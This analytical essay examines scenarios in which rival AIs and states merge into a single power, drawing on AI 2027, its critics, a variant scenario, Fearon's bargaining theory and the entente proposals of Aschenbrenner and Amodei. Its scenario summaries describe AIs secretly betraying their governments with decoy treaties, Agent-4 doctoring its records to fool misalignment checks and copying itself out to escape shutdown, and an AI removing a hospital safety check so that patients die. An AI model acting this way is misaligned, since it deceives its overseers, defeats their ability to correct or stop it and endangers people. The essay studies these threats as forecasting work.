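In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China and wants to do research forever, collecting resources from the stars. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger than DeepCent-2 and China, so Safer-4 gets rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. A calculation like those in game theory sets the exact shares. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so it would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet in exchange for an extra few percent of space.

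The AIs also draft a decoy treaty that gives both countries practically everything they want. They design Consensus-1 to enforce both the decoy and the real bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so the American government signs the peace treaty knowing that DeepCent-2 has betrayed China.

Both countries start replacing their chips in August. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, wins the presidential election in November. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then democratic elections. The superintelligences on both sides had planned it for years. Similar events take place elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government with United Nations branding and "obvious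 U.S. control".

### Counting the powers

The number of powers at the end depends on the level, as it did in the case of Northland and Southland.

| What to count | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs that enforce the settlement | One, Consensus-1 | One, Consensus-1 |
| States | None | One dominant state, the US, behind a world government |
| People directing the AIs | None | The 10 to 20 members of the committee, or whoever replaces them |
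| Parties with a stake in space | Two misaligned AIs, through Consensus-1 | Two, the American side and DeepCent-2 |

Consensus-1 keeps these numbers from changing in both endings. In the slowdown ending, it must put enforcing the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Once it runs on most of the chips in both countries, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own machines. Consensus-1 is therefore a singleton by Bostrom's test for treaty bodies.

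The slowdown ending is less clear about what power humans hold. After the switch to Consensus-1, Kokotajlo and colleagues still describe a committee that controls the AIs and an ever-improving adviser, Safer-∞, but they don't say how Safer-∞ and Consensus-1 divide the work. On the reading that fits best, the committee commands the American AIs within limits set by a treaty it can't cancel. It could remake China, because the bargain allows that, but it couldn't take back DeepCent-2's part of space.

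DeepCent-2 therefore has a claim to a share of the universe but is not a power, because the claim is worth something only if Consensus-1 enforces it. The Chinese AI in the race ending is in much the same position. Consensus-1 turns the Earth into Agent-4's idea of utopia, full of laboratories and datacenters. A note to that ending adds that the utopia also accommodates the Chinese AI's wishes, but leaves out the details because they "didn't seem important". The two AIs divide the future without fighting, and the description of the result barely shows that there were two.

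In *AI 2027*, China goes from being a great power to having no independent power by signing a treaty. The scenario's summary lists war, a deal and "effective surrender" as the three ways the race to superintelligence can end between countries. Beijing thinks it has chosen a deal, but the treaty amounts to effective surrender because China's own AI has negotiated against it.

To describe who holds power, Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow the word "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, where it means people able to shape all later generations as they please. The conditioners are the Agent-4 collective and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the members of the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

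### Does the committee give up its power?

The slowdown ending stops in 2030 without settling who rules the future, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider two answers plausible. Until then, the committee has had hard power but has mostly left democratic politics alone. AI 2027 argues that this can't last and that the committee must eventually either surrender its power or use it. AI will be so cheap that anybody can use it to find out who really runs the country, and people who found out would want the power returned to elected institutions. The committee could stop them only by permanently keeping honest AIs out of the public's hands, which Kokotajlo and colleagues would count as subverting democracy.

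The committee might give up power because its members disagree. Some may prefer a world where power is widely shared, and they could go to the press or to Congress if colleagues plotted against democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee backed by every AI in government, industry and the military. But if the committee is split, neither faction can use the AIs against Congress, and members who would have gone along with a quiet plot may not want to defend it in public. Power could then pass to Congress and from there perhaps to the public. Each time the group in power grows, it becomes more likely to grow again, because a bigger group will probably contain more people who care about outsiders. And if some in Congress wanted to seize power, others might be able to delay them until the next election.

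The case for the other answer starts with who reaches such positions. Some have no moral objection to seizing power and would try it if they expected to win. Others have broken the law while rising to their positions and fear what a superintelligent investigator would find once they lost control. They would also have the easiest route to power in history. Safer-∞ could recommend a plan with an extremely low risk of failure, perhaps one that avoided violence, or one that kept elections going while steering public opinion. Members who objected could be placated with small concessions, overruled or purged.

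Earlier events in the story give some support to the hopeful answer. In November 2027, several committee members fantasize about training the AIs to be secretly loyal to them. Some hold back out of decency, and others because they fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. The committee then lets its members read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, so that nobody can secretly get superintelligent help with a plot. During the 2028 election it gives both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle.

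One of these safeguards gets weaker as the stakes rise, though. In 2027 people can read Safer-1's reasoning, so a secret loyalty would be hard to hide. They can't fully read Safer-3's reasoning, and with Safer-4 they depend on what weaker AIs tell them.

In March 2028 the committee discusses whether the AIs should balance everyone's interests, and whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, but it mostly avoids deciding. Even under the democratic answer, if the committee later hands its power to Congress, a few hundred American legislators will control the government of the whole world. Hard power would still have a single holder, though more people would have a say in how to use it.

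Kokotajlo and colleagues think Safer-4 would have foreseen all of this, so the real struggle probably took place in 2028, and every committee member knows the outcome by 2030. Their summary is less even-handed than the full text. It labels the result "OpenBrain Committee Takeover" and adds that the committee "thankfully" uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Rodriguez and Cox, looking back in 2026, likewise describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Both descriptions leave out the possibility that the committee steps aside.

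### Where critics would change the endings

Max Harms reviewed the scenario month by month in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as his personal view. Harms considers the race ending the only realistic one and thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree. They say the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

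Both endings assume that one American company gets far ahead of the rest. Harms calls this "very wrong", because the leading companies are close together and those behind benefit from the leader's progress as researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. OpenAI once had a clear lead and then lost it. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 response*, adds that the scenario is inconsistent because DeepCent stays close to OpenBrain while Anthropic and Google DeepMind are absent.

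Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, has answered this criticism in a passage that Gatlen quotes. He argues that most industries have a technological leader, and that a very fast intelligence explosion would magnify even a short lead. This explains why coming second would be such a disadvantage, but not why DeepCent comes second instead of an American company. In the plot, DeepCent comes second because it stole Agent-2 and pooled a whole country's resources. But the other American companies could have pooled their resources too, and together they have five times DeepCent's compute.

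Gatlen also doubts that a President would take on Google, Meta and xAI at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede in a note that consolidation would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by including them. The slowdown ending depends on the merger, because without it several American AIs, each with its own committee, might have taken part in the bargaining of July 2028.

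Agent-4's quiet shutdown is a second weak point. In the scenario, Agent-4 does not try to escape its datacenter because it expects to design its own successor if it keeps everyone's trust. Harms replies that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027* and will know that the committee might shut it down. It would therefore escape as a precaution and set up retaliation in case anyone switched it off. It could also campaign for legal personhood, and countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia might host it in return for its help. The slowdown ending would then include at least one more power, protected by a state.

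Kokotajlo and colleagues judged that, for Agent-4, the risk of getting caught escaping outweighs the benefits. They say they could be wrong, for example because making a successor loyal might be hard, or because a company in a race might respond to an escape with hasty fixes that don't work. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an early 2026 variant written with the team's help, has Agent-4 resist its shutdown and gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind.

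The race ending has a similar problem one step later, when Agent-4 has to align Agent-5. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is that Agent-4 has a 7.4% chance of solving alignment well enough in a single month to trust Agent-5 with its future, and he expects it to stall. Kokotajlo and colleagues think alignment is easier for Agent-4 than for humans, partly because Agent-4 can build copies of itself into its successor. If Gatlen is right, DeepCent has longer to catch up, and Agent-5 may not exist in time to make a pact.

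AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism* acknowledges that many people, including the host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the scenario underestimated China's chance of catching up with or overtaking America. Harms wouldn't be surprised to see China level or ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. The scenario favors America mainly because American companies have 70% of the world's compute.

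China gets the smaller share of space because it has less compute, but its government falls because DeepCent-2 doesn't care about it and trades it away. A loyal DeepCent-2, even if just as weak, could have given up some distant galaxies and insisted on China's independence. The world of 2030 would then have had two states, with Consensus-1 protecting each from the other. The slowdown story ends with a single dominant state because OpenBrain paused to fix its AI's alignment and DeepCent didn't. Harms finds that pause hard to believe, since national leaders would tend to see a misaligned AI as a management problem and ask for better oversight.

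Other countries barely affect either ending. In October 2027 European leaders demand a pause, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, but the demand has no effect. In 2028 Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", some Europeans call for their own AI effort but lack the capabilities for it, and the rest of the world watches itself grow irrelevant. Two years later everyone is joining a world government. Harms expects other countries to cause more trouble, because if America and China both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to other countries and start new projects.

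Nuclear weapons are the biggest gap in this part of the story. Russia, India, Pakistan, France, Britain and Israel could all do terrible damage with theirs in 2028 without any AI of their own, and the slowdown ending doesn't explain how they lose that ability or why they give it up. The notes to the race ending include one possible mechanism among the weapons that Agent-5 might design. A few thousand undersea drones would find and follow an enemy's nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once.

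## How rival AIs could merge into one

In both endings of *AI 2027*, two powers become one although neither defeats the other. The method, which the slowdown ending describes in more detail, has four steps:

1. The rival AIs agree on how to divide the future.
2. Together they design a successor whose first duty is to enforce the agreement.
3. Chip factories switch to tamper-evident chips that can run only treaty-compliant AIs.
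4. Both countries replace their old chips at the same pace and check each other's progress.

A shared successor AI would achieve little without the special chips, because either side could restart its old AI whenever the odds looked good. The chips also simplify inspection, because if a chip can run only one AI, inspectors only need to identify the chip. Normally, military and civilian computing look much the same from outside, so inspectors would have to pry into a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

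If each side starts with 100 units of computing power and one defects when both have replaced 30% of their chips, the defector still controls 70 units. It faces the other side's 70 old units and the 60 units running the successor, half of which are in the defector's own datacenters. The table also covers the case where one side starts with five times as much computing power as the other, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

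| Share of chips replaced | Equal sides: defector against the rest | Stronger side defects | Weaker side defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 500 against 100 | 100 against 500 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 | 70 against 530 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 | 40 against 560 |

The stronger side could still win by defecting when 30% of the chips have been replaced, and it loses that ability only at 40%. But if it preferred the deal when it was five times as strong as its rival, each delivery of new chips gives it less reason to defect. Once it has replaced more than half of its chips, it can't win by defecting however weak its rival is. This is why the AIs in *AI 2027* need to replace only a supermajority of the chips. The two sides replace their chips at the same pace so that neither is bound while the other can still back out.

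The table crudely treats chips as if they were soldiers. A defector might, for instance, cut the power to the successor's chips on its own soil. With equal sides at 30%, the defector would then have 70 units against 100, better than 70 against 130 but still worse than when it started.

### Why rivals would want a deal

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of why enemies should prefer a bargain to a fight. As Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), war destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should always be some division of the prize that leaves both better off than fighting. Let p be A's chance of winning, and let a war cost A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize. A can expect p − c_A from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. Both sides therefore do better than war with any split that gives A a share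 between

p − c_A and p + c_B

If AI A has a 0.7 chance of winning a war with AI B over a prize worth 1, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, A expects 0.6 from the war and B expects 0.2. Both would do better with any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8.

This result requires that neither side is risk-seeking and that the prize can be divided. Galaxies are easier to share than the Spanish throne, which Fearon gives as an example of a prize that is hard to divide because two princes can't easily take turns as king.

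Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states still go to war. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that it can't safely reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians by revealing how it planned to win, because that would have spoiled the plan.

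The other explanation is the commitment problem, and it matters more for AI. Suppose A's AI is improving faster than B's, so A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95. A will then refuse any share below 0.85, which leaves B with at most 0.15. B can get 0.2 by fighting today, so it fights, although both sides would prefer a lasting 70/30 split. A might sincerely promise to keep to that split, but B knows that a stronger A would have an incentive to demand more. In Fearon's account, B attacks now because it expects a bad peace later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

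A could try to compensate B in advance. Even if A handed over everything available today and left B the full 0.15 later, B would still fight unless today's goods made up at least about 6% of the whole prize. For AIs dividing up space for the rest of time, today's goods are worth far less than that.

Surprise attacks cause a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With costs of 0.1 each, at least one side gains by striking first under any split if A's chance of winning is more than 0.2 higher when A strikes first than when B does. Two AIs that could each cripple the other with a sudden cyberattack might be in this position.

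Rivals can escape this problem if they can transfer the sources of power. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. Chips are harder to trade, because giving them to a rival makes the rival stronger in the next negotiation. Finland had the same worry in 1939, when Stalin demanded a few small islands and the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. According to Powell (2006), bargaining over sources of power, preventive war and preemptive attack all involve the same basic mechanism. The chip swap deals with it by transferring both sides' chips to an enforcer that neither controls, so A no longer has the machines that would raise its chance of winning to 0.95.

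Fearon himself doubts that AI would cause such a sudden shift. In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or building a nearly perfect defense against them, would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. He adds that the rival could respond with decoys, random choices or smuggled bombs. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. If Fearon is right, the weaker country has much less reason to attack early, and also less reason to accept a shared successor. Citing Karl Mueller's chapter, the editors point out that fear of a shift could have the same effect as a real one. If B's leaders believe the figure will rise to 0.95, they may attack even if it would have stayed at 0.7.

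### One goal made from two

The successor needs a goal that both sides accept. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent likes better. The textbook way to combine two of them is a weighted sum:

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here w is A's weight, a number between 0 and 1 set by bargaining. If A and B have the same beliefs, any plan that can't be improved for one without hurting the other maximizes a weighted sum of this kind. Utilities have no natural units, so A and B also have to agree on a scale, such as 0 for losing a war and 1 for owning everything.

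A weight of 0.7 doesn't necessarily give A 70% of space. If each AI's utility is simply its share of space, every galaxy adds more to the weighted sum when it goes to A, so the successor gives A all of them. The sum divides space between the two AIs only if each extra galaxy is worth less to its owner than the one before. With logarithmic utilities, for instance, A's share exactly equals its weight. Two AIs that value every extra galaxy equally would do better to write fixed shares into the treaty, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do when they bargain over property rights in space. A weighted sum has the advantage of producing trades automatically, such as giving Earth to the only side that cares about it.

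When the two sides have different beliefs, fixed weights are usually a bad deal for both, as the AI researcher Andrew Critch proved in 2017. Instead, as evidence comes in, each side's weight should be multiplied by the probability it had assigned to that evidence. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks an experiment has an 80% chance of success, while B thinks 40%. If it succeeds, the weights move to 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If it fails, they move to 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. Both would accept this bet, since each expects its own weight to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58.

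A merger on these terms could slowly turn into a takeover. After five independent events, each twice as likely under A's beliefs as under B's, equal weights would become 32 to 1 in A's favor. The successor would then serve A almost entirely, even though no one had broken the agreement. But the weights would shift only if the two sets of beliefs still differed after the merger. Fearon cites the economist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should hold the same beliefs. If that is right, two AIs that pooled everything they knew would have no differences left to bet on, and the weights would not change.

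### A closer race that ends the same way

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, signed by "Steven", tests how much of the *AI 2027* story depends on one company being far ahead. The two main changes are that OpenBrain has close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent, and AIs better at manipulating people.

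China steals Agent-2, as in the original, and turns it into an AI called Deep-1. OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their AIs reason in a form that people can't read. Elaris at first keeps its AI's reasoning readable to protect its reputation for reliability, and falls behind. Then NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software to make it faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph finds that the AI had known about the danger. The company more than doubles the share of its computing power it devotes to safety, and Elaris uses the resulting research to build an aligned AI, Elara-3.

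By September 2027, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to find out that it is misaligned. If it escaped on its own, it would have little computing power and no powerful allies, so it lets Chinese hackers steal it. At DeepCent, Deep-1 gets around the company's monitoring and talks to a few copies of Agent-4. The two misaligned AIs then enter something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout the company. They don't need Consensus-1 to merge, because neither can seize power without the other.

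In October, a leaked memo about Agent-4 pushes NeuroMorph and Elaris to merge. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for misalignment. Agent-4 has already doctored its records, and it points out anything suspicious in Elara-3's, so the results look ambiguous to human scientists. The President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. DeepCent also freezes its copies, but Agent-4 has already sent itself to cryptocurrency-mining farms and regional cloud providers around the world.

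China now has the most capable AI, which it has renamed Deep-2. The President responds by selling most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Agent-4 leaks itself across the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. Washington offers a share of its AI computing power to countries that open their datacenters to inspection, and gives close allies limited votes on its Oversight Committee. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Brazil and Iran, reject the offer and run Agent-4. Many governments put it in charge of drones and missiles, and it hacks into other governments' military software. It also works with terrorist groups to make viruses.

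Even so, Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and America's advantage in computing power will soon put Elara-3 far ahead of them. On December 4, an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacenter in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. On Elara-3's advice, the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but does not escalate further. The two misaligned AIs decide they probably can't provoke a war big enough to cripple humanity's defenses, so they offer Elara-3 a deal.

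Deep-2 gets 50% of space and Agent-4 gets 25%. Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies, and can do as it likes with Earth. Elara-3 reports all of this to the White House, while the other two tell their governments only about a public arms control treaty. The three AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both the full deal and the treaty.

The special chips take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, the countries shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the chips that remain, so that nobody can train a new AI. Consensus-1 starts work in the spring of 2028 and runs on most AI chips by the end of the year, when a speed limit replaces the ban on AI progress. In the following decades, the Chinese government and other authoritarian regimes fall, countries join a US-led world government, and humans settle their quarter of space.

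### Why the weaker side gets three-quarters

Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, yet they end up with 75% of space. Steven attributes this to Elara-3 having much more to lose. It hates the death and destruction of war and, like the people it represents, would rather have a guaranteed small share than risk everything. The other two AIs expect to become irrelevant if they do nothing. They also care about sheer quantity, so to them even a small chance of controlling whole galaxies is worth a high risk of destruction.

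Fearon's formula gives a sense of how strong these motives have to be. If the two misaligned AIs would win a war with probability 0.1, a 75% share for them is within the bargaining range only if war would cost Elara-3's side at least 65% of the prize. That seems a lot, but the required cost can be much lower if Elara-3 dislikes risk. Suppose it values a guaranteed quarter of space at 0.8, on a scale where all of space is worth 1. It will then accept the quarter even if war costs only 0.1, because a 90% chance of everything, minus that cost, is also worth 0.8. Such preferences are not far-fetched, since humans would hardly notice the loss of distant galaxies for a very long time.

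The split between Deep-2 and Agent-4 is two to one in Deep-2's favor because Deep-2 has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any country that hosts Agent-4.

This scenario differs from the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American side gets most of space, mainly in how space is divided. Both endings have a single enforcer. That isn't strong evidence that close competition leads to a single power, because the three American companies have become one by November. The scenario doesn't cover the harder case, in which several American AIs are still independent when the bargaining begins.

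### What Steven and Kokotajlo make of it

Steven expects companies in a close race to be more reluctant to slow down, to release powerful AIs sooner, and to build more varied AIs. The early releases may help, because the public and the government react faster once they have seen what AI can do. More variety makes it more likely that somebody builds an aligned AI and that somebody builds a misaligned one.

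In a contest with a misaligned AI, an aligned AI has the truth on its side and can win human support, which in the story means American computing power. The misaligned AI can exploit any area where attack is easier than defense, and it doesn't have to ask permission. Steven also argues that certain qualities are self-reinforcing. Elaris's honest AI helps its developers notice when its alignment drifts, so its successor is honest too. Governments that take advice from Elara-3 make better and better decisions, while those that listen to Agent-4 make worse ones.

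Steven was surprised that the ending came out so close to the original in its polarity. Drafts without Consensus-1, and drafts in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations, "both ran into various problems." Steven admits taking the idea from *AI 2027* and doesn't know whether the result reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the world. Steven also found it hard to say whether the deal would hold or collapse into world war, and chose this ending partly because it was easier to work out.

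Kokotajlo comments that the scenario's rush of upheaval followed by a grand treaty is "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises. He thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a third world war might have followed. He had not previously thought carefully about two misaligned AIs cooperating after one was stolen. He admits that Agent-4's quiet shutdown was a flaw in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

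### Can the designers trust what they build?

The method depends on AIs being able to give a more capable successor exactly the goals they want, which their human makers could not do. In Steven's scenario, the three AIs are fairly sure, but not certain, that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1. Designing it together helps because each AI can search for hidden features that favor the others. This helps less when one AI is much smarter and can hide things that the rest can't find.

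They don't need complete trust, however. In the earlier example, B gets 0.2 by fighting. A treaty might promise B 0.3 but leave it with nothing if the successor secretly serves A. B still does better by signing if it puts the chance of betrayal below one in three. The wider the bargaining range, the more doubt the two sides can have and still gain from signing.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 also have to convince Elara-3 that their weapons are real, but, like Japan in 1904, they would weaken themselves by giving details. The scenario avoids this problem because Elara-3 already suspects what they have.

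Hidden chips are most dangerous before the swap is complete. *AI 2027* estimates that a secret cluster with 5% of the former computing power could do research at about 5% of the former speed. Over a year, that adds up to 18 days of full-speed research. At Safer-3's full speed, which is 200 times the normal human pace, those 18 days would produce ten years of ordinary progress while everyone else made none. The danger shrinks after the swap, because any AI on the secret cluster has to compete with one that runs on nearly all the world's chips. The speed limit must still be high enough to keep Consensus-1 ahead of any hidden AI.

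By Fearon's logic, a party gets a share because it could make a war destructive, but only if somebody bargains on its behalf. China could make a war very destructive, but its AI uses that threat to win a share for itself. The countries that host Agent-4 are in the same position. Their drones and missiles give Agent-4 its bargaining power, but the countries get none of what it wins. Steven says leaders accept Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, can't see through the AIs' tricks and have few alternatives besides war. These governments might still fight if they learned the truth in time, especially since neither misaligned AI has managed to break into any country's nuclear command system.

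### A ruler or a court

Steven describes Consensus-1 as an impartial arbiter and compares it to a government that people set up so that their neighbors won't rob them. A court decides less for itself than a government does, and Consensus-1 mostly resembles a court in Steven's ending and in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. It enforces boundaries within which the parties pursue their own plans. In the race ending it is a ruler, because it has inherited both AIs' goals and pursues them itself.

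Such a court could become a ruler if the treaty left gaps. No treaty written in 2028 could cover every dispute over unvisited regions of space, or settle what should happen if one party splits into factions that each claim its share. Consensus-1 would have to fill such gaps, and no higher authority could overrule it. It may not have to accept a change to the treaty even if all the parties agree on one, since its first duty is to the treaty. Human courts depend on other people to enforce their judgments, and legislatures can rewrite the laws that courts apply. Consensus-1 commands the machines that carry out its decisions, so it holds the hard power even if it only ever keeps the peace.

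## A US-led coalition wins: Situational Awareness and the entente

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei describe a one-power future that people bring about, whereas Consensus-1 comes from a bargain between machines. In their future, a US-led group of democracies gets so far ahead in AI that everyone else does better by accepting its terms than by competing. This ending depends on the AIs doing what their owners want, which both writers think might not happen.

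### From an intelligence explosion to a settlement

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he extrapolates from trends in computing power, spending and algorithms to AI that can do any remote job by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later. Chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness* gives slightly later dates, with the intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030.

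*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition's weapons and sensors were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

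Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times normal speed, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which fits the comparison. A three-month lead would fit it only if military technology advanced about 100 times as fast as normal.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the first superintelligences might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built many new weapons. The Gulf War isn't evidence for this, and Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Against a nuclear-armed enemy, he argues, better sensors could find submarines, mouse-sized drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon doubts such an attack because it would depend on untested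 steps like these.

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to be running some form of AI project, which he calls The Project, by 2027 or 2028. It might be a joint venture between cloud companies, AI companies and the government, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. In his scenario, the leading companies "voluntarily" merge, Congress approves trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He argues that companies can't do this alone because they can't keep Chinese spies out, competition pushes them to skip safety work, and nobody elected their chief executives to command what he considers the most powerful weapon ever built.

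He presents this as a forecast that holds whether or not people like it. Others in Washington had similar ideas. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) reports that in 2024 a US congressional commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI with general human-level ability. It also cites a RAND report that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. In January 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project asked the President for similar "moonshot" programs in its memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025).

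*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that electricity was also powerful, quick to spread and essential in war, yet it never led to a Manhattan Project. In September 2026, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* still described the status quo as a few "unencumbered tech companies" racing for customers and investors. Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to 2028, so it could still come true.

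The Project leads to an inner and an outer agreement between countries. The inner one resembles the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their parts of the chip supply chain, and NATO its industry. The outer agreement resembles Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Countries outside the inner circle, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody will use it to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on technologies with military uses.

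Once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China a deal. America would guarantee "noninterference in their affairs" and share the benefits of AI, and China would accept nonproliferation and safety rules. Aschenbrenner considers an earlier treaty fanciful because a lead of months could become permanent, giving each side too much to gain from a secret crash program. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating.

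### What Aschenbrenner leaves open

*Situational Awareness* says little about the world after the settlement, beyond "a semblance of stability". Aschenbrenner admits that almost nobody has worked out who would command The Project or how checks and balances would apply to it. He suggests involving Congress and having the Senate confirm key officials. Once the danger has passed, he expects companies to develop civilian uses in a free market while the government keeps the military ones. But he gives no test for when the danger has passed, and nobody outside the government could end its monopoly.

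Aschenbrenner also doesn't explain why a far stronger United States, under a later president, would still keep its promise to China. He wants "radically different values" to flourish because he doesn't know which ones are right and trusts competition to correct mistakes. His settlement would allow this as long as the people who command superintelligence agree with him.

### The entente, step by step

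In October 2024 Amodei proposed a similar route in *Machines of Loving Grace* and called it an entente, a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would:

1. secure the supply chain for AI, especially chips and the machines that make them
2. scale quickly, building more powerful AI before anyone else does
3. block or delay rivals' access to chips and chip-making equipment
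4. use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick
5. offer the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries that support its efforts to promote democracy
6. isolate its worst adversaries until they, too, do better by taking the bargain and giving up the contest.

The last two steps reinforce each other. Each country that joins makes the coalition stronger and leaves the others with fewer partners, so joining becomes more attractive for the next one. Bostrom's example of a singleton with no central authority grows in much the same way, as holdouts eventually do better by adopting everyone else's moral code.

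Amodei thinks even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition could turn it into a lasting advantage. His best case is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently have the upper hand. But he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favor democracy or peace, and says the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" without great effort.

Amodei hopes the coalition could provide people in the remaining autocracies with information and AI services that their governments couldn't block, without having to conquer those countries. Srđa Popović helped bring down Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia and wrote about how to break people's fear of a dictator. Amodei suggests that a superhuman AI version of Popović in everyone's pocket might help dissidents around the world.

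### How Amodei's position changed

Amodei's argument moved closer to Aschenbrenner's between 2024 and 2026. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he accepts that AI will probably help build better AI but expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine. By January 2026 he was worried about this effect, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he warns of a "runaway advantage". Such an advantage would make the outcome of the race more important, because the country in front might stay there.

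Amodei also became more pessimistic about autocracy. The pocket Popović works only if the government can't find the people who listen to it, but the 2026 essay describes an AI that reads the world's electronic messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government. Drones would also carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. He thinks this kind of repression may be the default outcome in China.

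He therefore thinks a balance of power is not enough. Several countries might each use powerful AI to crush their own populations, like the three superstates in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Nobody would have a way out, even though the world would be multipolar.

On China, the earlier essay refers to "our worst adversaries" who might one day take the bargain. The 2026 essay ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among threats and calls for ending all sales of chips, chip-making tools and datacenters to it. Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The coalition would restrain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI. He mentions a stronger position, that autocracy may become unacceptable as a form of government, just as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

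Democracies themselves rank second, non-democratic countries with large datacenters third, and AI companies fourth. In 2024 Amodei had described companies only as partners that governments would need. He now wrote that a company could use its products to brainwash its users, and that companies might publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware.

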